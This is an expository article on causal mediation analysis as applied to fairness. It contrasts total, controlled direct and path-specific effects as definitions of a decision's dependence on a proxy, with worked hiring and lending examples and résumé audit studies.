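# Total, controlled direct and path-specific effects as definitions of a policy's dependence on a proxy

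## What it means for a decision not to depend on a proxy

Causal mediation analysis is a branch of statistics that splits the effect of one variable on another by the routes it travels. Medical researchers use it to ask how much of a drug's benefit comes from the drug itself and how much from other things patients do because they take it. In discrimination cases, it separates an employer's response to an applicant's sex from the employer's response to qualifications that differ between the sexes. The same mathematics covers any rule that turns information into decisions. People often say loosely that a decision "does not depend" on some feature of the case. Mediation analysis gives this claim several exact meanings, and a rule can satisfy one but fail another.

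An imaginary firm scores applicants for a bookkeeping job. The score rises with years of experience and with a university degree, and it falls by three points if the applicant lives in the East district. The scoring rule is a policy. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines a policy as a sequence of decision rules that dictates an agent's action from what the agent has perceived and done so far. The firm's policy is the simplest case, a single rule applied once per applicant. A clerk, a committee, a formula or a language model could supply the rule. The score is the action, Y, and the address is the proxy, P, the variable whose influence on the action is in question. Addresses arouse suspicion because they can stand in for class or ethnicity. In other cases the suspect variable is the protected attribute itself.

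### The firm as a list of assignments

A structural causal model is a list that shows how each variable gets its value. For the firm it has four lines:

- D ← U₁ (degree: 1 for yes, 0 for no)
- P ← some function of D and U₂ (address: 1 for East, 0 for elsewhere)
- M ← 5 − 2P + U₃ (years of experience)
- Y ← 40 + 5M + 10D − 3P (score)

The arrow in each line means that the right side produces the variable on the left, so terms can't be moved across it as in school algebra. Experience helps determine the score, but raising the score by hand would not give anyone more experience. The U's are background factors, which cover everything the model leaves out, such as luck, family and temperament. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) define a structural causal model as a set of background variables, a set of variables inside the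 model, one function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The values of the U's determine all the other variables, so one setting of the U's describes one complete case, in this example one applicant.

Only the last line is the policy. The other three describe the world that sends the firm its applicants.

An intervention, written do(P = 0), sets the proxy from outside. In the model, this means replacing the line for P with P ← 0 and leaving the other lines unchanged. Judea Pearl illustrates this in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* with a garden sprinkler. Normally the season determines whether the sprinkler runs. If someone turns it on by hand, the season no longer affects whether it runs, but wet pavement is still slippery for the same reason as before.

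A counterfactual is a question about a case that has already happened, such as what an applicant would have scored with a different address. Pearl's procedure answers it in three steps. Suppose the applicant lives in the East, has no degree and has four years of experience, which makes the score 57. The first step is to work out the background from these facts. Since 4 = 5 − 2 + U₃, U₃ is 1. The second step is to replace the line for P with P ← 0, and the third is to run the list again with the same background. Experience comes out at 6 years and the score at 70, so the same person would have scored 13 points more.

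### Three ways for an address and a score to go together

In this model East applicants score lower for three reasons. First, the policy takes off three points for an East address, which is the direct arrow from P to Y. Second, the East has few employers, so people who live there have two years less experience, which lowers their score by ten points at five points a year. Experience is a mediator, because the proxy affects it and it affects the action. Third, graduates tend to live elsewhere, and the firm rewards degrees. If 20% of East applicants have a degree against 70% of the others, the East average falls by another five points. The degree is a confounder, a common cause of proxy and action, so this last difference is not an effect of the address.

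The firm's records will show an average gap of 18 points. They would show the same gap if the firm used quite different rules on the same applicants:

| What the policy scores | Average gap in the records | Change if an East applicant had lived elsewhere | Change if only the address differed and experience stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience (5 a year), degree (10), address (−3) | 18 | 13 | 3 |
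| Address only (−18) | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Experience only (9 a year) | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Degree only (36) | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who sees only addresses and average scores cannot tell these four policies apart. The correlation between address and score is a sum, and data on more applicants would estimate that sum more precisely without separating its parts.

An observed association can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. In a medical example by Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if doctors had given the drug to everyone, 25% would have survived, and if they had given it to no one, 40% would have. The doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. These patients do well on the drug, while it kills the others, few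 of whom receive it.

Recording more variables does not by itself solve this problem. The same chapter points out that any pattern of dependence among the observed variables can be reproduced exactly by a model in which none of them affects any other and a hidden common cause produces all the dependence. Data alone also do not determine the direction of influence. The chapter's example has three yes-or-no variables in a chain, X → Z → Y, where each link copies the previous value with occasional errors, and a second model that runs the chain backwards. The two models produce identical data. If each link has a 10% error rate, setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.82 in the forward model and leaves that probability at one half in the backward one. For decisions, timing usually rules out the backward chain, since applicants have addresses before they have scores, but it does not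 rule out a hidden common cause.

Closing the gap requires an assumption. As Pearl puts it, "behind every causal claim there must lie some causal assumption". A quantity is identifiable if the available kind of data, together with the stated causal assumptions, determines its value. Suppose the firm records degrees and an analyst assumes that the degree is the only common cause. Comparing only people with the same degree status then removes the five confounded points and leaves the 13 that an actual change of address would bring. If the analyst also compares only people with equal experience, three points remain. The two adjustments use the same arithmetic, but *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* explains that adjusting for a common cause blocks a path that was never causal, while adjusting for a mediator masks part of the effect under study. Which of the two an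 analyst is doing depends on the direction of the causal arrows, which the analyst has to supply.

An experiment can replace some of the assumptions. If a housing lottery assigned addresses at random, degrees could not influence them, and the unadjusted gap in scores between the two groups would estimate the 13 points.

### No effect on whom?

Suppose someone runs that lottery and finds no gap at all. The finding still has more than one reading. Write Y₁(u) for the action in case u with the proxy set to 1, and Y₀(u) for the action in the same case with the proxy set to 0. "No effect" can then mean:

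- at the case level, that Y₁(u) = Y₀(u) for every single u;
- at the distribution level, that Y₁ and Y₀ take each value equally often, whichever individuals get which;
- at the average level, that Y₁ and Y₀ have the same mean.

*Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects* (Athey, Nareklishvili and Spiess, 2026) compares the three claims. Statisticians associate the case-level claim with Ronald Fisher and the average-level claim with Jerzy Neyman. The paper's tests address the distribution-level claim. The case-level claim implies the distribution-level claim, which in turn implies the average-level claim, but the reverse implications do not hold. For example, a policy that gives East applicants 0 or 100 by coin toss and all other applicants 50 has an effect on the distribution but not on the average. When the action is yes or no, the share of yeses determines both the average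 and the distribution, so those two claims are equivalent, but the case-level claim is still distinct.

A small example shows how separate. Let the action be

Y = P xor U,

where U is a fair coin independent of the proxy, and "xor" gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. To make it less abstract, let U record whether an application number is odd (1) or even (0), and let Y = 1 mean an interview.

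| Application number | Action if P = 0 (elsewhere) | Action if P = 1 (East) |
|---|---|---|
| Even (U = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Odd (U = 1) | 1 | 0 |

If everyone's address is set to the East, half of the applicants get interviews. If everyone's address is set to somewhere else, half still do. The average effect is therefore zero, and the distribution of outcomes stays the same. But both rows of the table differ between the two columns, so every applicant's outcome would change with their address.

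The construction is Pearl's, with a different story and the coin relabelled. In his version, a clinical trial, half of the treated patients die, and so do half of the untreated. The treatment may do nothing, or it may be that half the patients die if and only if they get it and the other half die if and only if they don't. Under both accounts, a quarter of the patients fall into each combination of treatment and outcome, so no statistical test on the trial data can distinguish the accounts, however large the trial. But a patient who took the treatment and died would certainly have died without it under the first account, and would certainly have lived under the second. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) turns the example into a bet on a coin toss. Neither guess is better on average, but in any given round the other guess would have reversed the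 result.

For a yes-or-no action, the average effect is the share of cases in which the proxy turns a no into a yes, minus the share in which it turns a yes into a no. Changes in opposite directions therefore cancel, and the average can understate how often the decision depends on the proxy. In this example, they cancel completely only if odd and even application numbers are equally common. If 60% of the numbers were odd, moving everyone to the East would lower the interview rate from 60% to 40%, an effect of 20 points, even though the address would still determine the outcome in every case.

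Athey and colleagues state their distribution-level claim within groups of cases that share the same recorded characteristics, which makes it stronger than a claim about the whole population. An auditor who sorted the applications by odd and even numbers would find the dependence, because within each group the interview rate jumps between 0% and 100%. The finer the groups, the closer the distribution-level claim comes to the case-level one, and if the groups captured all of U, the two would coincide. Otherwise, testing the case-level claim requires running the same case twice with the background unchanged. This is rarely possible with people, so experiments seldom settle case-level questions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost every structural causal model, even complete knowledge of the effects of all possible interventions leaves some counterfactual questions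 open.

### Which routes to excuse

Besides choosing how strong a claim of "no effect" to make, one must choose which influences the claim covers. American employment law shows why this second choice matters. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001, Pearl (2013) quotes a 1996 appeals court ruling that the central question in any discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted in the same way had the employee been of a different race, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same". This is a case-level question, since it concerns one employee, and it excludes any effect of race or sex on the employee's qualifications. Without the quoted clause, the question would include those effects and may well have a different answer. *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) works through a hiring model with gender,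 work experience and an evaluation, and warns that analysts who confuse the two questions can reach contradictory conclusions about fairness when gender affects experience.

The definitions from mediation analysis differ in this respect. Under the total effect, a decision depends on the proxy if the action would change had the proxy been different and everything downstream of it had responded. This definition leaves out only the association that comes from common causes. For the bookkeeping firm, the total effect is the 13 points. This figure depends on the city as well as the firm, so it would shrink if employers moved into the East, even if the scoring rule stayed the same.

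The controlled direct effect is the change in the action when the proxy changes and the mediators are held at one chosen value for everybody, say four years of experience. The natural direct effect instead holds each applicant's experience at whatever it would have been without the change in the proxy. Neither counts the proxy's influence through experience as dependence on the proxy. In this firm both effects are three points, because the penalty for an East address is the same at every level of experience. They differ when the penalty depends on the applicant's experience.

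To use a path-specific effect, we list the routes that count and ask whether the action would change if the difference in the proxy affected it only through those routes. Suppose the firm also marked applicants down for a long commute. A critic who accepted the commute as a fair business concern but objected to the lost years of experience would include the route through experience and leave out the one through the commute.

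So choosing among these quantities means choosing which routes of influence to excuse, and the scores don't determine that choice. Someone who holds the firm responsible only for how it uses an address will look at the three points. Someone who thinks an employer should not pass on the disadvantages of growing up in the East will look at all 13, even though ten of them come through experience.

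## A predictor built to cancel its proxy: the total effect

A critic who blames the bookkeeping firm for all 13 points has the total effect in mind. Pearl defines it as the difference between two averages:

total effect = E[Y | do(P = p′)] − E[Y | do(P = p)]

E stands for the average over all cases.

A policy can use the proxy in its formula and still have a total effect of zero. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) show how to build such a policy. They separate a protected attribute, such as race, from its proxies, such as a person's name or the language spoken at home. They do this because nobody can run an experiment that changes an applicant's race, but an experiment that changes a name is easier to imagine. In their terms, a predictor exhibits "no proxy discrimination" if its output has the same distribution under do(P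 = p) for every value p of the proxy P. This condition applies to the whole distribution, so it is stronger than requiring the average total effect to be zero.

### Building the predictor

Suppose a lender scores each applicant's risk of default. The proxy P is how unfamiliar the applicant's name sounds to local employers, X is the number of months the applicant has spent out of work, and S is how recently the applicant's family immigrated. All three are measured as differences from their averages to keep the arithmetic short.

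- S ← N₁
- P ← S + N₂
- X ← S + 2P + N₃
- Y ← aP + bX

The N's are independent noise terms, each with variance 1. Employers pass over people with unfamiliar names, so each unit of P adds two months out of work. Recent immigration adds a month in other ways, for instance through a lack of contacts. X is therefore a mediator and S a common cause. The lender chooses only the weights a and b in the last line.

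The procedure of Kilbertus and colleagues has four steps:

1. Intervene on the proxy by replacing its line with P ← p.
2. Substitute the other lines into the policy until only p and the root causes remain. Here Y becomes ap + b(S + 2p + N₃), or (a + 2b)p + b(S + N₃).
3. Require Y to have the same distribution for every p. This forces a + 2b = 0, so a = −2b.
4. Fit the one remaining weight, b, to past data.

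The result is Y = b(X − 2P). In effect, the lender calculates how much the name changed each applicant's months of work and subtracts that change from the record. With b = 1, the score equals S + N₃ for every applicant, and P drops out. If the name changed months of work by β per unit instead of two, the constraint would be a = −βb.

The lender needs the name to do this. If it left P out of the formula and scored Y = X, the total effect would be 2, because each unit of P would still add two months to X. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that leaving out the proxy is enough when no causal path leads from the proxy to any of the remaining features, but here a path leads from the name to X.

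### The shortcut that fails

An analyst could instead fit the line that best predicts X from P and subtract the prediction from X, but this correction is too large. In this model the covariance of X and P is 5 and the variance of P is 2, so the slope is 2.5 and the new score is X − 2.5P. The name causes only 2 of those 2.5 months. The other half month appears because S raises both the name's unfamiliarity and the time out of work. The name therefore has a total effect of −0.5 on the new score.

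Kilbertus and colleagues state the general result as a theorem. If the proxy's influence on the features is additive and linear, any predictor that is a function of X − E[X | do(P)] has no proxy discrimination. The subtracted term, E[X | do(P)], is the average X would have if someone set P from outside. A regression instead estimates E[X | P], the average of X among people who have that P. The two agree if every causal path from the proxy's causes to X runs through the proxy, but the direct arrow from S to X violates that condition. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore warn against treating "regressed-out" features as a fair version of the data.

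| Score | Total effect per unit of P | Change per unit of P if X stays fixed | Correlation with P |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (name left out) | 2 | 0 | 0.94 |
| X − 2P (four-step procedure) | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| X − 2.5P (regression) | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

Each score has a zero in a different column, and a row can have two zeros only if the lender ignores both X and P. Three lenders could therefore each claim that their scores do not depend on names, and each could support the claim with a correct calculation.

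The bottom row also shows why data can mislead about causes. P affects X − 2.5P by two routes, yet P and X − 2.5P are uncorrelated. Methods that infer causal graphs from data commonly assume that such exact coincidences do not occur, which is called the faithfulness assumption. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that violations are unsurprising when people design predictors, because a designer may create the coincidence deliberately.

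### What a zero total effect rules out and what it excuses

A zero total effect means that the proxy has no net influence on the prediction when all paths are counted together. The lender that scores Y = X cannot defend itself by saying that its formula leaves out names, because the name still affects the score through the employment record.

The total-effect definition allows association through a common cause. The score X − 2P still has a correlation of 0.5 with P, because recent immigrants have both less familiar names and more time out of work. Kilbertus and colleagues knowingly accept this under what they call the benevolent viewpoint, in which a protected attribute may influence the prediction by any path that does not pass through a proxy.

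The excuse can help the lender a lot. Suppose its losses rise one for one with months out of work. Without the constraint, it would use Y = X. With the constraint, the best weight is b = 2, because people with a high S + N₃ also tend to have unfamiliar names, and so have even more months out of work than S + N₃ accounts for. This score explains 8 of the 14 units of variance in X. Applicants still score one point worse, on average, for each unit of unfamiliarity in their names. If the lender had to remove the correlation with P instead, its best score would explain only 1.5 of the 14 units.

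Requiring a zero total effect also allows a predictor to depend on the proxy through routes that cancel. X − 2P depends on the name twice, once through X and once directly, with opposite signs. Kilbertus and colleagues use a separate term, "potential proxy discrimination", for the mere existence of a path through a proxy. They say "potential" because the paths may cancel.

### Does cancellation amount to independence?

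The case for saying yes is that X − 2P equals S + N₃ for every applicant, and the name influences neither S nor N₃. So if an applicant had grown up with a more familiar name, the score would have been the same.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this case with an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer observes car colour and race but not aggression. If it prices on colour alone, it overcharges people of that race. In a linear model, a regression on both colour and race gives race the weight that cancels its influence on colour, so the premium depends only on aggression. The insurer therefore has to include race in the regression to keep it from affecting the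 price. It doesn't have to impose the cancellation separately, because the cancellation also gives the most accurate prediction.

But the lender's rule itself responds to names. If two applicants have each been out of work for ten months and their names differ by one unit of unfamiliarity, their scores differ by two points. A judge who applied the "everything else had been the same" test to the finished application would find a difference in treatment, although it favours the applicant with the less familiar name.

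Cancellation is also fragile. Pearl discusses a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots but prevents pregnancies, which also raise the risk of clots. If the two influences happened to balance, the pill would have no total effect on clotting, but few people would call it inert, and the balance would shift in a population with fewer pregnancies to prevent. Similarly, if employers became fairer and an unfamiliar name set an applicant back one month per unit instead of two, the lender's score X − 2P would have a total effect of −1 even though its formula hadn't changed. A lender that had never used names or anything they affect would not need to update its formula to keep the total effect at zero.

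So the applicant's score is independent of the name in the sense that a different name would have left it unchanged, as long as the model of the job market is right. The lender still takes names into account, and much of the disagreement over such predictors comes from confusing this kind of independence with ignoring names. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), a survey of the competing definitions, finds that some are based on statistical dependence, some on causal effects and some on intentions, and concludes that there is no single clear definition. A definition based on intentions would treat the lender's aim of undoing a disadvantage quite differently from a plan to exploit names.

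### What averages can hide

In the published NIPS (2017) reviews of the paper by Kilbertus and colleagues, one reviewer imagined a case in which a person's name affects their past employment, which in turn affects the prediction. The reviewer asked whether averaging over employment histories could hide discrimination against people with a particular history, and suggested that an individual version of the definition might be closer to what people mean by fairness.

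*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that confirms the worry. A college has two departments. Department A admits only qualified men, and department B admits only qualified women. Half of all applicants are qualified, and men and women apply to the two departments equally often. If every applicant were a man, a quarter would get in, and likewise if every applicant were a woman. (The paper prints one half for both rates, but its own equations give a quarter.) The total effect of sex is therefore zero, and the distribution-level definition is also satisfied, even though sex decides the outcome of every qualified applicant.

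Applicants' choices can produce the same result. In another example from the paper, both departments select on hobbies, a proxy for sex. One department admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female ones, and the other does the reverse. The college as a whole admits 32% of each sex, which happens if four out of five applicants of each sex apply to the department that mostly rejects that sex.

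Salimi and colleagues respond by fixing other variables as well. In the first example, if the department were set to A for everyone, half of the men would get in and none of the women. They call a policy interventionally fair if no such difference appears, whichever other recorded variables are fixed and whatever values they are given. Under this definition, both colleges' policies are unfair. But the xor policy from the previous section still counts as fair if nobody records whether the application number is odd or even.

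Kilbertus and colleagues offer two variants of their definition. One requires only that the average output be the same under every do(P = p). Suppose an unfamiliar name adds one month to X per unit of P for half of the applicants and three months for the other half, so that the mean effect is still two. Raising P by one unit then lowers X − 2P by a point for the first half and raises it by a point for the second. The average doesn't change, so the predictor satisfies this variant. It still violates the original definition, because the variance of the scores is 2 when everyone has P = 0 and 3 when everyone has P = 1.

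The other variant, the individual one that the reviewer preferred, requires the output to have the same distribution under every do(P = p) among people with the same features X = x. A policy that uses only P and X therefore passes only if its formula doesn't respond to P when X is held fixed. This reverses the verdicts. X − 2P fails and plain X passes, although plain X penalizes applicants for every month of employment they lost because of their names. The reviewer's remedy does stop opposite effects at different values of X from averaging out, but it also allows any effect of P that passes through employment.

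### The same person with a different attribute

Despite its name, the individual variant compares different people rather than following one person through a change of name. For example, it compares an applicant who has P = 1 and ten months out of work with someone who has P = 0 and also ten months out of work. Since X = S + 2P + N₃, S + N₃ is 8 for the applicant and 10 for the other person, so the two differ in more than their names. If the applicant had P = 0 instead, they would have had eight months out of work, and their score X − 2P would still be 8.

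Kusner and colleagues define fairness by comparing a person with their own counterfactual. For someone with attribute A = a and features X = x, they apply the three-step counterfactual from the bookkeeping example, using a probability distribution over the background where the facts do not settle it. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every such person, changing the attribute to any other value leaves the distribution of its output unchanged.

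They reject a definition based only on do(A = a), because opposite effects on different people can cancel, as in the xor policy. They point out that saying no such cancellation occurs in a particular case is itself a claim about counterfactuals.

X − 2P is counterfactually fair if the attribute is the name, but not if it is S, since one more unit of S raises the score by a point. The definition also makes no exception for routes that seem reasonable, although Kusner and colleagues sketch a version that does. Their definition compares distributions, not individual outcomes, for people who share the same recorded facts, so a policy that also relies on an unrecorded coin flip can pass even if changing the attribute reverses every outcome. Salimi and colleagues raise this point with their version of the xor example. Kusner and colleagues also state a stricter condition, that the two outputs must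 be equal with probability one, but they prefer the weaker one, partly because it's unclear whether adding independent randomness to a decision is unfair. The two conditions coincide if the policy is a fixed function of the recorded facts. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, take the stricter view that a regulator should demand the same outcome for each applicant, not just equal probabilities.

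Meeting this requirement usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Kusner and colleagues tested this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting their first-year grades. They assumed that race and sex affect entrance-test scores, earlier grades and first-year grades.

| Inputs to the prediction | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Test score, earlier grades, race and sex | 0.873 |
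| Test score and earlier grades | 0.894 |
| What remains of both after regressing out race and sex | 0.918 |
| An estimate of the student's underlying knowledge | 0.929 |

The bottom two predictors are counterfactually fair if the assumed models are right. Regressing out race and sex is valid here because nothing in the model causes them, so the confounding that spoiled X − 2.5P cannot arise. To check the other two predictors, the researchers simulated students with a different race or sex. The predictions shifted with race, even when race was not an input. They hardly shifted with sex, because the fitted links from sex to grades and test scores were very weak. Because these simulations rely on the causal model, they illustrate the definition but do not test whether the model describes real students.

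### When every good policy must respond

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use the concept of a response incentive to answer whether a fair policy can also be the best one. A policy responds to a variable if some intervention on the variable changes the decision in at least one setting of the background factors. This is the exact opposite of "no effect" at the case level. An optimal policy is one that maximises expected utility, such as the accuracy of a prediction, and the variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

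Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from gender and high school. In the assumed graph, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects later grades, and gender affects nothing relevant. A response incentive on a variable is possible if a causal path still leads from it to the decision after removing every input that adds no useful information to the other inputs. Gender is removed, but the path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so an accurate predictor may have to respond to race even though race is not an input. If the university withholds the high school from the predictor, the path disappears.

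A theorem then shows that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. If there is no response incentive, some optimal policy never responds to the attribute, and that policy is counterfactually fair. Conversely, suppose some optimal policy is counterfactually fair. It may still respond to the attribute in single cases if it makes random choices, since fairness constrains only the distribution of decisions. But we can replace each random choice with a fixed pick from the decisions the policy would have made with positive probability. The new policy is still optimal and doesn't respond to the attribute in any case, so there is no response incentive. The distribution-level and case-level conditions are equivalent here because the theorem is about whether any fair optimal policy exists, and the randomness can always be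 removed from such a policy.

For the lender whose losses rise with X, the most accurate score is X itself, which responds to the name. Every optimal policy is therefore counterfactually unfair with respect to names, and using X − 2P deliberately gives up accuracy. The insurer with the red cars gives up no accuracy, because its optimal premium cancels race exactly. Seeing this requires the actual coefficients as well as the graph. Race is a useful input for working out aggression from car colour, so the path from race to the premium survives the deletion step. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a graph shows which incentives are possible but not how large they are. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends the approach to settings with several decision-makers.

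### Finding the total effect

An experimenter can find the total effect by assigning the proxy at random, as in the housing lottery. The lender's applicants would have to receive their names before they looked for work, so that the names could affect their employment histories. If the experimenter changes the name on a finished application, the history stays the same and the experiment misses the effect through X.

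Without an experiment, an analyst can adjust for the common causes, as with degrees at the bookkeeping firm, provided that someone has recorded them all:

E[Y | do(P = p)] = Σ E[Y | P = p, S = s] × Pr(S = s), summed over all values s

The sum weights each value of S by its share of the population. In the example, regressing X on both P and S gives P the correct weight of 2 instead of 2.5. The total effect is a + bβ, so an auditor who can read the lender's formula needs the data only to estimate β, which describes the employers and not the lender.

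All of this assumes a correct graph and, for the cancelling predictor, a correct formula for the proxy's influence. Another of the NIPS reviewers thought both would be hard to obtain in real cases of race or gender discrimination, where almost everything may affect everything else, but added that rival methods share at least one of these weaknesses. Chockler and Halpern describe how a missing arrow can produce a false zero. Suppose a bank's system infers from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion determines those holidays, but if the bank's model has no arrow from religion to them, changing the applicant's religion in the model changes neither the holidays nor the decision. Chockler and Halpern therefore want the regulator to check statistically whether the inputs reveal protected attributes, in addition to running interventions in the model.

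The case-level claim is harder to establish because experiments seldom settle it. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) identifies conditional independence as one of the only testable implications of case-level invariance. For the score X − 2P, the score and the name should be unrelated among applicants with the same S. Testing this can refute the claim but not prove it, as the xor policy shows. A designer can guarantee the claim in advance by using only inputs that the attribute does not affect. This requires knowing what the attribute affects, but no equations. However, as Kusner and colleagues admit, few recorded facts about people are unaffected by race or sex.

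In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) study a neural network that makes predictions from tables of personal records. They create two altered copies of each record. In the first, they change only the sensitive attribute. In the second, an eight-billion-parameter language model also edits the features it predicts would change as a result, without causal rules from the researchers. The network's response to the first copy excludes any effect through other features, because every mediator keeps its original value. Only the response to the second copy approximates the total effect, and its accuracy depends on how well the language model guesses the causal relationships.

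## Swapping the name on a fixed résumé: the controlled direct effect

By 1970, researchers in Britain were already testing employers by changing one field of a job application and leaving the rest alone. In this method, called a correspondence audit, researchers send employers invented applications, vary the applicants' apparent origin and count the replies.

In modern audits the usual signal is the name, and the quantity they measure is the controlled direct effect. Let P be the name and M everything else on the résumé. For one particular résumé m,

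controlled direct effect at m = E[Y | do(P = p′, M = m)] − E[Y | do(P = p, M = m)]

Both terms put the same résumé in front of the employer, so only the name differs. The average is over whatever the experimenter does not set, such as who opens the application. Each value m of the mediator has its own effect, so a mediator with k levels has k controlled direct effects (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014, *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*). Robins studied these contrasts in 1986.

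### Two audits of American employers

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They adapted the résumés from ones that real job seekers had posted online and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool. Most advertisements received two from each pool. Within each pair, they randomly assigned one résumé a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh. They chose first names from Massachusetts birth certificates and checked how people in public places in Chicago perceived them. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not perceive them as Black names.

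Résumés with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for résumés with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, the difference of 3.2 percentage points is an effect of the names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) compared how much individual companies discriminate. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 large companies, usually eight per job. A Black-sounding name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, from a base of about 25%. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost replies.

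Men and women got replies equally often on average, but the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Clothing shops tended to favour women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men. Each company has its own policy, so we can infer little about any one of them from an average gap of zero across all 108.

### Zero at every résumé

Effects can also cancel within a single policy. Suppose a firm gives applicants ten points per year of experience and takes off five for a Black-sounding name. It interviews people who score from 40 to 55 and considers anyone above 55 overqualified.

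| Years of experience | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name | Effect of the Black-sounding name on getting an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20, no interview | 15, no interview | 0 |
| 4 | 40, interview | 35, no interview | −1 |
| 5 | 50, interview | 45, interview | 0 |
| 6 | 60, no interview | 55, interview | +1 |

The firm takes five points off every application with a Black-sounding name, but an auditor who sends only résumés with two or five years of experience will find no effect. An auditor who sends all four kinds equally often and compares the averages will also find no effect.

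Pearl's definition rules out both mistakes. The proxy has a controlled direct effect in a given case if changing it alters the action at some setting of the other variables. It has none if changing it makes no difference to the action at any setting. Richardson and Rotnitzky call the claim that this holds for everybody the sharp null hypothesis of no direct effect. Because the claim is about every individual case, an audit that reports averages can refute it but not establish it.

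The 2004 audit probably contains a real example of an effect that varies with m. Bertrand and Mullainathan first compared stronger and weaker résumés using their own sorting. Then they used a third of the data to work out which résumé features attracted callbacks, and ranked the remaining résumés by those features.

| Résumés | Callbacks, white-sounding names | Callbacks, Black-sounding names | Gap in points |
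|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, by the researchers' judgement | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.3 |
| Stronger, by the researchers' judgement | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.1 |
| Weaker, by predicted callbacks | 7.18% | 5.37% | 1.8 |
| Stronger, by predicted callbacks | 13.60% | 8.60% | 5.0 |

A better résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest one explanation, that busy employers stop reading when they see a Black-sounding name. Credentials further down the page could then help only applicants with white-sounding names, so the gap between the two groups would grow with the quality of the résumé.

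The evidence for this widening is weaker than it looks in the table. The gap grows by 1.8 points under the first method and 3.2 points under the second, with standard errors of about 1.6 and 2.0 points if we treat the callbacks as independent. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four under the first method and one time in ten under the second.

If the widening is real, the headline figure of 3.2 points is specific to a mix of half stronger and half weaker résumés. An audit using only the stronger ones would have found 4.1 points. Kline and colleagues caution that audits can also miss bias against applicants with qualifications outside the range tested.

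### Why an experimenter can measure it

The controlled direct effect is the easiest direct effect to identify, because an experimenter can set both variables in its definition. If the experimenter assigns names and résumés at random, applications with different names do not differ systematically in any other way. The average under do(P = p, M = m) is then the average response to applications with that name and résumé, and the effect is the difference between these averages for two names on the same résumé. The natural direct effect, which the next section covers, requires knowing what each person's résumé would have been under another name.

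If the policy is a computer program, the auditor can submit the same résumé twice with different names. If the program makes no random choices, the difference between its two outputs is exactly the effect of the name for that résumé. An employer who received two identical résumés would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent different ones to each advertisement. Employers favoured white-sounding names in 8.4% of advertisements and Black-sounding names in 3.5%. We can't conclude that the second group of employers preferred Black applicants, because they may have preferred the résumés that carried those names.

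An auditor can't try every possible résumé, but one who can read the program's code and sees that it never uses the name can conclude that the effect is zero at every m. Removing names before the screener sees the applications gives the same guarantee, as long as no other field reveals them.

### Working from records

Without an experiment, an analyst must assume that the world did something close to randomising. Richardson and Rotnitzky set out Robins's conditions, which are weaker than full randomisation of both variables. People with different names must be comparable to begin with, at least among those with the same recorded background. And among people with the same name and the same recorded history L, nothing unrecorded may influence both the mediator and the decision. L may include things that the name itself has affected. Under these conditions,

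E[Y | do(P = p, M = m)] = Σ E[Y | P = p, L = l, M = m] × Pr(L = l | P = p), summed over all values l

To see why the weights matter, suppose parents choose names at random, and an unfamiliar name makes it harder to get to know people in a trade. Only 25% of people with unfamiliar names have a contact there, compared with 50% of everyone else. Contacts help people gain experience, so 90% of people with a contact become experienced, compared with 10% of people without one. The employer ignores names, but interviews 50% of experienced applicants who have a contact and only 10% of those who don't.

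If everyone were experienced, the interview rate would be 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20% for people with unfamiliar names and 30% for the others. The controlled direct effect of an unfamiliar name, with experience as the mediator, is therefore −10 percentage points.

Two simpler calculations give wrong answers. The first compares only experienced applicants, whose rates are 40% and 46%, a gap of only six points. Few people with unfamiliar names become experienced without a contact, so those who apply with experience are unusually well connected. The second compares people with the same experience and the same contacts. The gap then disappears, because this comparison also removes the name's influence through contacts, which the definition counts as direct when only experience is held fixed.

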